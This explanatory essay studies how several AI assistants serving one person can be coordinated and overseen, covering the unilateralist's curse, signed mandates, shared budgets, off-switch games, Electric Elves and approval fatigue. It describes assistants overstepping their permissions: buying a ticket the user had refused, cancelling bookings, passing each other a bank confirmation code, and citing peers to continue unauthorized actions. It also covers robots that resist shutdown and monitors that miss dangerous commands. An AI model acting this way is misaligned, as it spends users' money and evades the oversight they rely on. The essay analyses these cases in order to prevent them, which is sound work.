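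Suppose Maya has five assistants, and any of them could accept an airline's offer to move her to a different flight. Accepting would leave her $100 worse off. Each assistant estimates this value with an independent error, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $100, and accepts if its estimate is positive. An assistant therefore accepts wrongly if its error is above $100, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one accepts is 58 percent. With three assistants, it would be 40 percent.

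None of the assistants is biased, since their errors average zero. But the decision is based on the highest of their five estimates, which is on average 1.16 above the true value.

A remedy should prevent bad actions without blocking too many good ones, so the table also covers an offer worth +1. The last column gives the average payoff if the two values are equally likely, which would be 0.50 with perfect knowledge.

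| How the assistants decide | Chance of acting if the value is −1 | Chance of acting if the value is +1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Any of the five may act | 58% | Over 99% | 0.21 |
| Any may act if its estimate is above 0.825 | 16% | 98.5% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% | 0.21 |

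Five assistants that act independently serve Maya worse than one. Requiring them all to agree is no better on average, because it gives the most pessimistic assistant a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Maya's money assistant had this kind of power when it cancelled her hotel room.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position reduce their willingness to act alone, or to block others alone, just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

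The first is to share evidence and reasoning, as in the row for averaged estimates. This works best in the example, but it has all the drawbacks for privacy and attention described earlier.

The second is for each agent to correct its own judgment. The raised bar of 0.825 requires no messages, but an assistant can set its bar only if it knows how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the action's value is itself uncertain, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best bar is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Maya would therefore have to tell every assistant whenever she added or removed one.

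The third is for each assistant to defer to the group's decision even when it disagrees. A majority vote limits the damage from one wild estimate, but it can go wrong when one voter knows something the others don't, as the calendar assistant did about Maya's leave. Language models also may not vote independently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that models trained to be agreeable tend to move toward an apparent consensus instead of checking for themselves. The group could also let one member decide, as in an example from Bostrom and colleagues where the tallest person decides. This puts Maya back in the situation described in the first row of the table and leaves the other assistants' evidence unused.

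The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse affects only naive agents. An assistant's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others act whenever their estimates are positive, their inaction means all their estimates were negative. Suppose each of the five assistants knows only whether its own estimate is positive or negative, and the sign is correct 84 percent of the time. With one positive estimate and four negative ones, the chance that the offer is good is less than 1 percent, so a rational assistant wouldn't accept it.

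But if every assistant reasons this way and never acts, the others' inaction is no evidence about the offer, and each should follow its own estimate after all. The solution is for each assistant to choose at random whether to accept when its estimate is positive. By the post's formula, each of the five assistants should then accept 46 percent of the time. Together they would accept 32 percent of the bad offers and 92 percent of the good ones, for an average payoff of 0.30. This is better than naive action but worse than having one assistant. According to the post, a majority vote does much better. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss rational agents, who set a higher bar for acting. The same reasoning leads to that higher bar when agents know the size of their estimates and not just the sign.

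Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues this, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. Bostrom's group gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed it. But they add that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it.

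So the right amount of extra caution for Maya's assistants depends on how cautious they already are. If their makers trained them to hesitate over every purchase, adding more caution could make them useless. Ellsberg's case is otherwise a poor guide, because Maya's assistants are supposed to follow her judgment rather than improve on it.

### When the assistants make the same mistake

We calculated the figures above assuming that the assistants make errors independently. But Maya's assistants may have read the same misleading email, or may run on similar models, which tend to make similar choices. The next table shows how their chance of accepting the bad offer changes as their errors become more similar.

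| How the assistants decide | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any may act if its estimate is above 0.825 | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because five assistants with identical errors behave like one. They also remove the benefit of voting and averaging, since assistants that make the same mistake all vote the same way. The raised bar still prevents bad actions but becomes too strict. The chance of accepting a good offer falls from 98.5 percent to 88 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and to 57 percent when the errors are identical.

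Maya will rarely know how similar her assistants' errors are. She therefore needs some limits that hold whatever the assistants believe.

### Permissions and signed mandates

Least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security, gives a program only the permissions it needs for its task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains why this is harder with an agent, because the agent chooses how to do the task. An agent preparing a report can process the records itself or send them to an outside service, which discloses them. Maya's travel assistant could look for a hotel by searching public prices or by uploading her past itineraries to a comparison site. Permission to find a hotel shouldn't automatically cover both methods.

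Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information that can guide a decision from authority to act on it. The Denver organizers' email was good evidence that Maya needed a flight, but the organizers couldn't authorize anyone to spend her employer's money. The calendar assistant could book the flight only because Maya had already given it permission to book work trips.

An assistant that passes part of a job to another should pass on only the permissions that part requires, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends. For example, an assistant that only has to summarize a document doesn't need permission to edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds support for narrowing permissions at every step, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

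Sellers and banks need to check these permissions too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines authenticated delegation as an arrangement that lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. At present, agents often log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens, a kind of digital pass, that name both the user and the agent. Such a token would also have shown Maya's money assistant whether she or the travel assistant had chosen each booking.

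A signed mandate states the limits of a permission in a form that others can check. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice authorizes one agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a more detailed version sold by their company, ChainIT. Its mandates can also specify the purpose, the permitted sellers and a limit on total spending. When a purchase needs a person's approval, the system computes a code from the exact payee, amount and other details, and the approval is valid only for that code. If Maya had approved the $460 ticket, no assistant could use her approval to buy the $380 one.

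According to Zhou and Zhang, two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools) and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, cover identity checks and broad permissions but not permissions for individual operations.

Even a perfect mandate proves only what Maya authorized, which may be more than she wants. The Lisbon purchase was within the money assistant's $500 limit, so a mandate with that limit would have allowed it.

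### One budget for all the assistants

Spending limits also need to cover the assistants together. If Maya lets each of three assistants spend $500 a month, they can spend $1,500 without breaking a rule. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks, for a total of 12.

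Showing agents a running total may not keep them within a shared limit. Heng gave teams of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the live count exceeded it in four of five. When the software counted the commands and blocked the twenty-first, no team could exceed the limit whatever the agents did, and average progress was no lower. Five runs are too few to show how much the live count helps.

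The assistants can draw on a single account or each have a separate share of the budget. Shares are simpler but less flexible. If Maya split $600 into $200 for each of three assistants, none of them could buy a $380 ticket, even if the other two had spent nothing. A single account avoids this, but every purchase has to be approved against it. One payment card with a firm limit would come close to a single account, though it wouldn't cover trips that the calendar assistant books through her employer's site.

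Checking the balance and claiming the money must also happen in one step. Blackburn and colleagues note that two simultaneous requests can together exceed a limit if both read the same balance. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a remedy in which each agent reserves the most it might spend and later gets back what it didn't use. This can be too cautious. With a budget of 60 and three agents that each need to reserve 31, only one can start, even if all three would spend much less.

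Budgets also need rules for failures and handovers. If the airline's website crashes while an assistant is paying, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) would keep the money reserved until the outcome is known. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands over work must also hand over part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its budget by handing over work.

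### Harmless permissions that add up

Permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose Maya's bank emails her a code to confirm large transfers. The money assistant may prepare transfers but can't read her email, while the calendar assistant, which may read it, has no access to her accounts. If the money assistant asks for the code and the calendar assistant supplies it, they can complete a transfer that the bank meant Maya to confirm herself.

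Messages that each look harmless can also combine to reveal protected information. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split a protected record among three agents. A reviewer that looks for the whole record in each message finds nothing wrong, but another agent then assembles the pieces and tries to send the result somewhere it shouldn't go. Of 480 prohibited uses, 413 went through when the reviewer checked the pieces separately, and none did when it checked them together. Either way, 459 of 480 permitted uses succeeded.

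Zhang and colleagues built these fragments to test the mechanism, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. When language models wrote the messages themselves, an agent recovered the protected record in only 3 of 60 cases. Even so, Maya could easily face a simple version of the problem. One assistant might tell an online seller when she will be away, and another might give the same seller her home address. The seller would then know when her home will be empty.

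*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a list of pairs of actions that agents may not combine in one session, such as reading bank records and then writing to strangers. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair on the list, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. The guarantee also requires the system to consider requests one at a time and to keep the list fixed during the session. A complete list covering somebody's whole life would be hard to write.

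Some violations can be detected only by comparing an assistant's behavior in different situations. Suppose Maya's calendar assistant is allowed to tell people when she is free but not why she is busy. If it offers fewer times around a confidential job interview than around an ordinary meeting, it leaks information about the reason, even though each offer contains only free times. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind.

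All these remedies need something that can monitor what several assistants do, so Maya loses some privacy. A checker that recorded only the type of each action, such as "read email" or "sent money", would preserve more of her privacy. It could stop the transfer, but it couldn't recognize the scattered parts of a protected record.

### Acting after a refusal

Suppose the travel assistant asks Maya about the $380 ticket to Lisbon, and she says no. An hour later, the money assistant receives an alert about the same fare and buys the ticket. Her refusal reached only the travel assistant, so the money assistant hasn't disobeyed her. The curse makes this likely. In the earlier example, stopping one of the five assistants reduces the chance of a wrong action only from 58 to 50 percent.

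Permission systems can have the same gap. *SARC* (2026) separates actions that everyone with relevant authority must approve from those that any one of them can approve. It warns against silently defaulting to the second rule, since an action may then go ahead without an approval it needed. *SARC* discusses human principals, such as a manager and a finance department, but Maya's setup has a similar default, because any assistant with permission to buy tickets can buy this one.

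Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as one independent chain of authorization remains. This makes sense if two departments share an agent and only one withdraws. It would be the wrong rule for Maya's refusal, which should block every way of making the same purchase. The refusal should also apply to work already under way, because a queued order or a running helper can continue after its permission ends.

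When Maya refuses a purchase, the assistants need to record the action she refused in a place they all check before buying. Recording "not this fare" would allow an almost identical ticket from another airline, while "no trips to Lisbon" would rule out a changeable ticket, which she might well accept. "No non-refundable tickets to Lisbon until she has her leave dates" is closer to what she meant and specifies when the refusal ends.

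Assistants also shouldn't treat each other's behavior as permission. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes several incidents in 2026 in which communication between agents helped spread unauthorized behavior, and some agents cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue.

### Side effects that no assistant causes alone

Well-meaning assistants can also cause harm that nobody thought to forbid. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of warehouse robots carrying large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor causes little trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. Each robot's plan is fine by itself but doesn't account for corridors.

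Their method uses a Dec-MDP, a relative of the Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor, which is given the severity of each side effect, then calculates a joint penalty for the plans and divides it among the robots. Each robot plans again, still putting its task first but avoiding its share of the penalty where it can.

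To divide the penalty, the monitor asks how low it could have been if robot i alone had done something different. Call that Rᵢ, and let R* be the largest penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's share is proportional to

½ × (R* + R − Rᵢ).

Suppose Maya's assistants have scheduled a client call, an early flight and an hour of tax forms on the same Sunday. She wouldn't mind any one of these, but together they leave her no rest. The joint penalty is 6, the largest possible. Moving either the call or the forms would reduce it to 2, but the flight can't move. The formula gives 5 for the call, 5 for the forms and 3 for the flight, so their shares of the penalty are 2.3, 2.3 and 1.4. Most of the penalty goes to the assistants that can reduce it, but the travel assistant still gets some.

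In a test with two real robots making deliveries, the share of side-effect states they encountered fell from 40 to 10 percent. A rival method designed to make each robot considerate raised the share to 47 percent, because each robot received a smaller penalty and became less careful.

The method assumes that the robots' tasks don't affect one another, but the tasks Maya gives her assistants often do. It also ranks every task above every side effect, whereas she might be happy to leave the tax forms for another week to avoid one. Above all, it needs a monitor that can already identify the side effects that bother her.

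### Paying for what can't be undone

When nobody knows what might bother Maya, her assistants can still limit how much they do that is hard to reverse. Price is a poor measure of how hard a purchase is to reverse. Under Maya's $500 limit, the changeable $460 ticket counts as a bigger commitment than the $380 one, although she could lose the whole $380 and would lose little by changing the $460 ticket.

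*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared budget from which each action deducts the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. If Maya set this budget at $400 for all her assistants, they could hold several refundable hotel rooms but buy only one ticket like the one to Lisbon.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in the period. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. A shared budget that charged 52 percent of each order's price, enough to cover the loss 95 percent of the time, kept losses within the tolerance in every run. With only ten agents, losses stayed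 within the tolerance even without a shared budget, so Maya's three assistants may have less need for one, unless their individual limits are high compared with what she can afford to lose.

The budget allowed only 14 percent of the purchases during the rush. It also failed when refunds became less reliable for everybody at once. When the average share recovered fell from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs, although the budget's records showed no problem. Maya would face a similar risk if several of her "refundable" bookings were with an airline that went bankrupt.

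Reversible actions can still cause problems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse persists in a milder form when agents can undo each other's actions, and that they may waste resources in a tug-of-war, as Maya's assistants did over her hotel room. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. The travel assistant can cancel a booking for free, but the hotel will already have Maya's travel dates.

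## When to ask the person, and which assistant asks

Maya's assistants could avoid many of these mistakes by asking her before they act. But every question interrupts her, and she uses assistants partly to save time. Each assistant therefore has to judge whether a question is worth asking, and when several need the same answer, only one of them should ask.

### What a question is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action worth u to the human, but it doesn't know u. It can act immediately, which bypasses her off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

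If she knows u and makes no mistakes, she allows the action exactly when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)] on average. A robot that doesn't ask can only act if its average estimate is positive and stop otherwise, which is worth max(E[u], 0). The gain from asking is the difference:

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a confident robot has no reason to disable the switch, because the human would use it only if the action were bad for her.

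In Maya's case, switching the assistant off just means that it drops its plan. Suppose an earlier flight home from Denver becomes available. The travel assistant's belief about what the change is worth to her follows a bell curve with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $100. Asking her is worth $51 and changing the flight without asking is worth $20, so asking gains $31. If the interruption costs her $15, the assistant should ask.

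Suppose all three assistants see the offer and each sends her the same question. Her first answer settles the matter, so the other two questions interrupt her needlessly.

| Assistants that ask | Gain from the answer | Cost of the questions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Three | 0.31 | 0.45 | −0.14 |

Each assistant would have been right to ask Maya if it had been the only one asking, but with three questions she is worse off than if nobody had asked.

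The formula also shows that the money assistant should have asked about the Lisbon ticket. It believed there was a 75 percent chance that she put price first. After asking, it would have bought the non-refundable ticket only if she did, for an expected gain of 0.75 × $80, or $60. Buying the ticket without asking had an expected gain of $10, so the question was worth $50.

### When the person makes mistakes

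All this assumes that Maya answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes as in the Boltzmann model described earlier. She allows an action worth u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from asking becomes

σ² × (average slope of that probability) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot).

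The first term measures how well her answers track the value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If her answers were unrelated to u, only the second term would remain, and her switching the robot off would provide no information about u.

For Maya's flight, the gain falls quickly as she becomes less reliable.

| How often she accepts a change worth $100 | Gain from asking |
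|---|---|
| Always | 0.31 |
| 88% of the time | 0.21 |
| 73% of the time | 0.11 |

In the last row, a question is worth asking if it's free, but not if it costs 0.15. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that when |μ| is no more than σ²/(2β), asking a free question is at least as good as not asking. Here, that condition holds for β up to 2.5. At β = 2.5, Maya would accept a change worth $100 only 60 percent of the time.

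Sometimes the assistant shouldn't ask at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and others, that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions.

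Relying on that argument is risky if the assistant is wrong about Maya's preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people should still be able to redirect it. If a faulty assistant is certain that Maya likes early flights, it may treat her refusal as a mistake. According to MIRI's announcement *New paper*, Carey instead proposes looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified piece of software works.

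Making assistants extremely unsure isn't a good solution either. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### What the question should contain

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption and found that always asking can be a mistake even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

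| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run the code?", the user's best policy is to agree only if she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. If it could tell her which code it had, she would get the right result every time, for an average of 2. So when Maya's assistants ask her a question, they should include anything they know that could affect her answer, such as the fact that the $380 ticket to Lisbon is non-refundable.

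Maya also needs the right choice of replies. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a 100-round game in which a robot proposes an action worth −1 and the human tells it to shut off. The robot can do better by staying on, because another action it hasn't proposed yet is worth 1 per round. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this, since the human can then reject one action without ending the game. Maya likewise needs separate replies for "not this ticket, but keep looking" and "stop looking for trips to Lisbon".

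Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that asking questions has no downside. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would do nothing its owner didn't want, but would be so annoying that it was practically useless.

### Electric Elves

Asking a question also takes time, because the assistant has to wait for an answer. A research group at the University of Southern California learned this in 2000, when it let software agents manage its meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves. Each researcher had an agent named Friday that tracked the researcher's location, rescheduled meetings when the researcher was late, offered the researcher as a speaker and ordered lunch.

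At first, each Friday learned from its user's past choices both what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while other people sat in the meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but four failures stood out once the system was running around the clock:

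- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again generalized from a few examples, and it acted when the time ran out.

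The problem with waiting forever was the inconvenience to everyone else. The time limit made Friday act on its own decision, which could be much worse than a late answer, since its guess about a meeting with the director was no better after five minutes than before. The repeated delays came from a rule that Friday had learned and was applying correctly, but that didn't account for how annoying 50 short delays would be.

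### Ask, delay, ask again

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of steps that says who gets to decide, for how long, and what happens if they don't. Its value depends on

- the expected quality of each possible decider's decision, Q;
- the probability p(t) that the person answers at time t;
- the cost W(t) of having no decision by time t;
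- the cost and effect of an action that buys time, such as delaying the meeting.

For the strategy "ask, then act", in which the agent takes over at time T, the expected payoff is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)].

The first part covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest. "Ask, delay, ask, then act" adds a delay in the middle, which does some harm once but makes the harm from further waiting build up more slowly for a while. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next minute without an answer does only as much harm as a minute without an answer 15 minutes before a meeting.

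Maya's Lisbon ticket shows when the extra step is worthwhile. Suppose the money assistant asks her in the evening, the fare expires at midnight, and the airline will hold it until noon for $12. As calculated above, the assistant expects the decision to be worth $60 with her answer and $10 without it. (The chances in the table are illustrative.)

| Where Maya is | Chance she answers by midnight | If not, chance she answers by noon | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, ask, then act |
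|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her laptop | 95% | 95% | $57.50 | $59.28 |
| At dinner | 50% | 80% | $35.00 | $49.00 |
| On a long flight | 5% | 10% | $12.50 | $5.85 |

Paying to hold the fare helps most when she is at dinner. If she is at her laptop, she will probably answer before midnight anyway, and if she is on a long flight, she probably won't answer by noon either. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where extra time was most valuable when the chance of an answer was neither very high nor very low.

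They also proved that no strategy or fixed number of delays is best in every situation. An agent should take back control of a decision once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. If the harm grows steadily and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, it never exceeds that advantage, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. In Friday's case, the harm grew faster and faster as people gathered in the meeting room.

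### How the new agents performed

The new version of Friday chose its strategy by solving a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the current state. The calculation covered about 2,800 states for each meeting and ruled out a fourth delay. The table gives the values of four strategies under the researchers' simpler mathematical model.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
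|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge losses in the third column come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign means much. Friday's actual strategies largely agreed with the model, except that Friday often delayed a meeting before asking its user anything.

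Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. None of the four failures recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. The researchers tested the system on themselves and didn't run the old and new versions side by side, but the improvement was clear.

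As the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday planned to ask more questions at first and then fewer. A wrong guess did little harm when the penalty was low, and Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule when the penalty was very high, so it needed help mainly in between.

Elaborate planning also wasn't always necessary. For choosing a speaker at the weekly meeting, three lines of code for "ask, then act" closed the bidding at about the same time as the full calculation. But in 70 percent of simulated cases with random groups of deciders, the best strategy involved handing over control more than once.

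Users could also set firm rules, for example that Friday must never move a meeting to lunchtime or must always ask in certain situations. Maya could set such a rule for non-refundable tickets, and it would apply whatever her assistants calculate.

### When people stop reading the questions

Each Friday agent had its own user, so a slow answer mainly delayed colleagues. Maya's assistants all compete for her attention, and recent evidence from coding agents suggests that attention fades quickly.

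Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

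If people approve 97 percent of ordinary commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only 11 percent. (This comparison mixes real users with testers, who weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful.) The off-switch game treats each answer as equally reliable, but here each question seems to make later answers less reliable. An assistant that asks Maya about trivial things therefore also makes her less careful when she answers the other assistants' questions.

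People may pay more attention to bigger questions. When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. That may only be because plans contain more to object to, but it would still make sense for Maya's assistants to show her the flight, hotel and meetings as one plan instead of asking for three separate approvals.

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used an automated check for most individual customers and small teams, which lets safe commands run. When the check blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approvals. The check stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions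 with manual approval and 2.4 percent with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

The check works better for clear dangers, such as deleting a database or emptying Maya's bank account, than for matters of taste. It couldn't determine, for example, whether she would rather fly home on Friday or Saturday.

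### Which assistant asks

If Maya's assistants can't agree on who should ask about the earlier flight, each could decide at random. If they all use the same probability, the best choice is 30 percent. The net result averages 0.07, less than half of the 0.16 she would get if they had chosen one assistant to ask. Sometimes two ask, and about a third of the time nobody does.

An assistant may also stop asking the person because another assistant is active. Agrawal and colleagues extended the off-switch game to several agents with one human overseer, going beyond the simpler cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and running both campaigns splits the budget. Each agent estimates that its own campaign is worth 0.48 and the other's is worth −0.48. Either agent would ask the marketing manager first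 if the other were switched off. When both are active, each launches without asking because the manager might choose only the other campaign. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had asked.

The agents in this example disagree about the facts, so sharing evidence might help. But even when agents agree, whether one of them asks can depend on whether the other acts. With the numbers Agrawal and colleagues use, an agent asks only if the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5. If its action is worth 0.4 alone and 0.55 when the other agent also acts, it will ask only if the other agent doesn't act.

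Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Maya's Denver flights don't meet that condition, since a second ticket adds nothing to the first. The result also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Her assistants could avoid that situation by sending their questions to one place.

### A common queue

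*Beyond Scene Description* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for blind people in virtual worlds. It has eight specialized agents, for tasks such as navigation, conversation and safety. Instead of speaking to the user directly, they send proposed messages to an "orchestrator", which removes repetition and scores each message. The score rises with the message's urgency, its relevance and the agent's confidence, and falls with the effort of listening to it. The orchestrator then picks the set of messages with the highest total score that fits within a limit on the user's attention. Safety warnings always go through, and if nothing is worth hearing, the system stays silent. Syed and colleagues haven't built or tested it yet.

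Maya's assistants could share a queue that works similarly. Suppose she is willing to spend three minutes on questions this evening.

| Question | Asked by | Value of her answer | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon? | Money | $50 | 3 minutes |
| Take the earlier flight home from Denver? | Travel and calendar | $31 | 1 minute |
| Is this small card charge correct? | Money | $8 | 1 minute |

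The queue first merges the two requests about the flight. This can be difficult because the calendar assistant might have asked whether to schedule a call for that afternoon, which depends on the same decision. Merging questions by the decision they affect would catch the overlap, while comparing their wording might miss it.

Syed and colleagues suggest a quick method, choosing items by their value per unit of effort. Here that method would select the flight and the card charge, worth $39 together, and leave too little time for the Lisbon question, worth $50. With so few questions, the queue can check every combination instead.

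The queue should also account for what would be lost by waiting. If the Lisbon fare expires at midnight and the airline's offer stands until tomorrow, Maya can answer the question about the fare tonight and the one about the offer in the morning, and still get the full $81. She shouldn't be asked anything that another assistant already knows. When she does answer, the queue should pass the answer to every assistant that needs it, so that none of them asks again or acts against it.

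The limit on her time also keeps questions from piling up. Scerri and colleagues point out that a person handed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. In the Lisbon example, if many other questions cut the chance of an answer by midnight from 50 to 25 percent, "ask, then act" would be worth $22.50 instead of $35.

Some questions will still miss the limit. The five-minute rule in Electric Elves failed because it let Friday take any action, including cancelling a meeting, once the time was up. Maya's assistants could instead take a reversible action, as they would in a conflict, or pay a small amount to keep an offer open until she has time to answer.

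## One assistant or many

A shared queue puts the assistants' questions in one place. Maya could go further and replace all three assistants with one that reads her email, books her flights and watches her bank accounts. It would have no other assistant's work to duplicate or contradict, and it would have read the email about swapping weeks of leave before it saw the fare to Lisbon.

### Why one assistant shouldn't do worse

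As noted earlier, an ideal assistant with all the evidence can't do worse than a team, because it could always do what the team would do. It can also use rules that no silent team could follow, such as one that makes the choice of ticket depend on both the email and the cancelled subscriptions. If γ is the single assistant's rule and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are the team's, then

max over γ of E[u(γ(s₁, s₂, s₃), θ)] ≥ max over (γ₁, γ₂, γ₃) of E[u(γ₁(s₁), γ₂(s₂), γ₃(s₃), θ)].

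Letting the team exchange messages doesn't change this, as Tran and Kiela (2026) show for language models in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Anyone who can guess the right answer from a team's messages can guess it equally well from the full information, because they can write the same messages themselves and then make the same guess.

Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, consider teams whose members all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. They prove that one copy of the model, playing each role in turn, will produce the same conversations as the team, with the same probabilities, if the tools behave predictably, the order of turns depends only on what is visible in the conversation, and both versions use the same random numbers (or none). The proof assumes that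 every role reads the same conversation, so it doesn't cover assistants that keep things from each other.

### What the argument assumes

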